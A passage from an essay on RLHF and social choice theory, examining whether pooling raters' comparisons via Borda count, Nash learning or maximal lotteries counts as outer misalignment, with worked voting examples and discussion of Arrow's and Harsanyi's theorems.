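By construction, the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average value, $\pi^*$. Averaging the inequality over users and answers gives $0\le L\,W(\pi_{\text{Nash}})-\ell\,W(\pi^*)$, so $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$ is at most $L/\ell = D$.

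The exponential result for standard training depends on an unusual combination of conditions. Nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest badly, but the KL limit confines the policy to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential growth to this mismatch between the compared answers and the starting policy. They studied a version of RLHF that caps rewards and found that, without the mismatch, its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so its mismatch was probably mild.

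If any gap between pooled comparisons and average welfare counts as outer misalignment, every method that learns from one comparison per user can be outer misaligned. The size of the distortion helps a developer choose among these methods, but this classification doesn't, because it can apply to all of them.

Better data could also narrow the gap. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. The method has to keep track of which choices came from the same person, which neither Borda count nor Nash learning does. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recovers the average preference of anonymous raters from how long they take to choose. Standard datasets don't record response times, although they would be easy to log.

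### If there was no target to miss

The opposite answer is that the A and B case is not an outer alignment failure, because the reward model correctly predicts that B will win 60% of comparisons. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit separate the direct alignment problem, whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from the social one, which concerns everyone else the system affects. A company that wanted a chatbot to match its raters' pooled choices has achieved its goal. The 40% who wanted A are objecting to the company's decision, much as people on the losing side of a vote may object to the resulting law. Calling their loss misalignment makes a political dispute look like an engineering fault and suggests that engineers should resolve it.

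This is persuasive about who should decide, but it overstates how neutral training is. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can match the comparisons exactly when there are only two answers, but often can't fit every pair when there are three or more. That is how the reward model in the colour example came to predict that red would usually beat blue, even though most people preferred blue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) accordingly treats the loss function as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

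Developers also choose the strength of the KL penalty when they train the policy, which affects how often it gives each answer. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the KL penalty is $\beta=1$, the best policy gives B 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives B 98% of the time. A developer who lowers the penalty to get more helpful answers therefore also nearly eliminates the minority's choice, which the comparison data doesn't justify.

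Some disagreements are factual rather than political. If raters disagree about whether a dose of medicine is safe, the designers' target was the correct answer before anyone voted, and the pooled answer can be wrong.

### If someone must name the standard first

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

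| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Borda count puts Z first with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. In the pairwise votes, X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results and puts Y first, so each option wins under one of three reasonable rules. A flexible reward model fitted to these voters would favour Z, and calling that a mistake requires first specifying which rule is right.

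Anyone who adopts Nash welfare as the standard must also say what counts as zero, which comparisons can't reveal. In the A and B case, Nash welfare favours A. Adding 10 to everyone's value for both answers changes nobody's choice, but the geometric mean becomes 12 for A and 12.16 for B, so Nash welfare now favours B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that a weighted sum of people's rewards, possibly plus a constant, is the only combination whose best policy is the same for every set of rewards that fits the data.

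Designers seldom state a standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in.

This third answer seems the best, but unfortunately it lets developers avoid the charge by naming no target, since they can miss only a target they have named. A few failures can be recognized without a detailed standard, though. Reward models with limited flexibility can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, and Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule avoids this. It is hard to believe the designers wanted that result. The A and B case is different because reasonable people could defend either answer.

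Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the aggregation rule explicitly. In one version, several people rank the same answers, the developers combine the rankings with a voting rule they have chosen, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developers then simulate ratings from a representative population and combine them with a formula for social welfare. Both versions put the rule in writing, so a reward model that departs from it has missed a stated target.

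Developers can sometimes avoid combining preferences. If a chatbot can give B to those who like it and A to everyone else, the average value rises to 2.6 and nobody gets less than 2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether the best distortion guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once under policies of this kind, which can use a user's saved instructions or memory. Personalisation doesn't help when one person's answer affects others. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems for separate groups could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict.

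### What maximal lotteries repair

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose at random. Let $M(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ over answers that no other set of probabilities $q$ beats on average:

$$\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,M(a,b)\,q(b)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every }q.$$

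For the 23 voters above, it gives Y a probability of 7/11, X 3/11 and Z, the Borda winner, only 1/11. Each of the three options has an average margin of zero against this mixture.

Nash learning has the same target. It starts with a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, then trains a policy against versions of itself. Without a KL penalty, the target policy is a maximal lottery.

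Maximal lotteries repair several faults of Borda count. An answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote always wins. Adding exact duplicates of an answer doesn't change the result, and neither does adding an option that the lottery gives no chance of being picked, such as green in the colour example. When majority preferences form a cycle, the rule spreads probability across answers instead of picking one arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates, which language models produce all the time, can still change the lottery.

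Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each case and one question about its favourite colour. In the five-person colour example, standard training produced a policy that nearly always answered red, while their alternative nearly always answered blue, the majority's choice. With green removed, both answered blue. When three people's preferences formed a cycle, standard training settled on green, while the alternative produced each colour about a third of the time. These experiments demonstrate the mathematics on one prompt, so they don't show how the method performs on ordinary requests.

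A maximal lottery ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the A and B case it always picks B, because 60% prefer it, and it would still pick B if B were worth nothing to the minority. This satisfies a designer who believes in majority rule but not one who wants to protect the worst-off. The lottery's guarantee on average welfare is better than Borda count's, but only in the worst case.

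### Why Arrow's theorem doesn't show misalignment

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only voting rule that meets three attractive conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. It must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Its order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues note that Mishra applied the theorem to RLHF in 2023.

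Arrow's theorem shows that designers can't satisfy all of its conditions at once. But a system is misaligned when it misses its intended goal, so breaking one of the conditions isn't misalignment if the designer never required it. A designer who required all of them wanted something that no parliament or committee could deliver either. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the independence condition, as Borda count does. Whether that is acceptable depends on the designer's goal.

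The theorem also assumes that the rule takes only rankings as input and must return a ranking. It doesn't cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences, or rules that return a lottery over the options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice.

Dai and Fleisig give further reasons for caution. Social choice theorists often assume a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. RLHF has neither, and its raters may not represent the people who will use the system. Its reward model also has to score answers nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of generalising from known preferences to new answers from that of combining conflicting preferences, and say that RLHF research has dealt almost entirely with the first.

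Some voting conditions therefore need rewriting before they apply. Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity covers people and answers outside the training data and requires a clear gap in scores only where everyone's preference is clear. They also argue that Arrow's theorem doesn't make public input hopeless, because the conditions that matter depend on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda count often works well but that important moral decisions might call for majority rule. A chatbot faces important moral questions as well as other kinds, but a single reward model applies the same rule to all of them.

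### If preferences are the wrong target

The standards discussed so far differ over how to combine preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that combined preferences should be the target at all.

The main technical argument for that target rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI each maximise expected utility, they all share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the premises. People sometimes can't rank two options, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral judgement that utility theory doesn't supply.

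They also point out that raters' answers may reflect neither their welfare nor their considered views. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The pooled answer may be accurate about enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. Or suppose most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning language. Counting everyone equally then trains the system to produce that language. It would be better to give more weight to the people the language harms, who also tend to know more about its effects.

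Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a voting rule as a tool and preferences as evidence about what matters. They think AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. On this account, outer misalignment is still possible, but it means breaking a standard that a chatbot's users and others would have agreed on. A chatbot could do that while maximising average preference perfectly. In the A and B case, its designers would have to ask whether the 40% could reasonably object to B, and the numbers in the table aren't enough to answer that.

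Negotiation may fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use standards people would hypothetically accept, and that agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, raises similar doubts about preferences but does not accept this remedy. It calls for a minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation, because a fair procedure may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that any attempt to remove the effects of addiction or bias from preferences has to rely on a moral idea from outside those preferences to decide what to remove.

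### Why the failure isn't inner

Whatever standard the designers choose, the fault arises before the policy responds to its rewards. Let $V(y)$ be an answer's value by that standard and $r^*(y)$ the score it would get from an ideal fit to unlimited comparisons. On a common scale,

$$r_\theta(y)-V(y)=\underbrace{\big[r_\theta(y)-r^*(y)\big]}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{\big[r^*(y)-V(y)\big]}_{\text{aggregation}}.$$

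Neither term includes the policy. A policy that gives B has learned what it was rewarded for. If B is the wrong answer, the objective was wrong, so the failure is outer by the 2019 definition. It is also outer on the second view, because training rewarded bad behaviour. If nobody has named a standard, $V$ and the aggregation term are undefined, but that doesn't make the failure inner.

The reward model has not generalised badly either, since more comparisons from the same people would still show that 60% prefer B. Even in the reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference, the weights minimise the loss. The failure comes from the loss and the limits on what the network can represent, both of which the developers chose.

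An inner alignment failure can still occur alongside an aggregation failure. Suppose the reward model rewards the answers the majority prefers on everyday questions but those the minority prefers on medical ones, and the policy is trained only on everyday questions. If the policy then gives the majority's answers to medical questions too, it has generalised badly from correct rewards, and a different voting rule wouldn't have prevented that.
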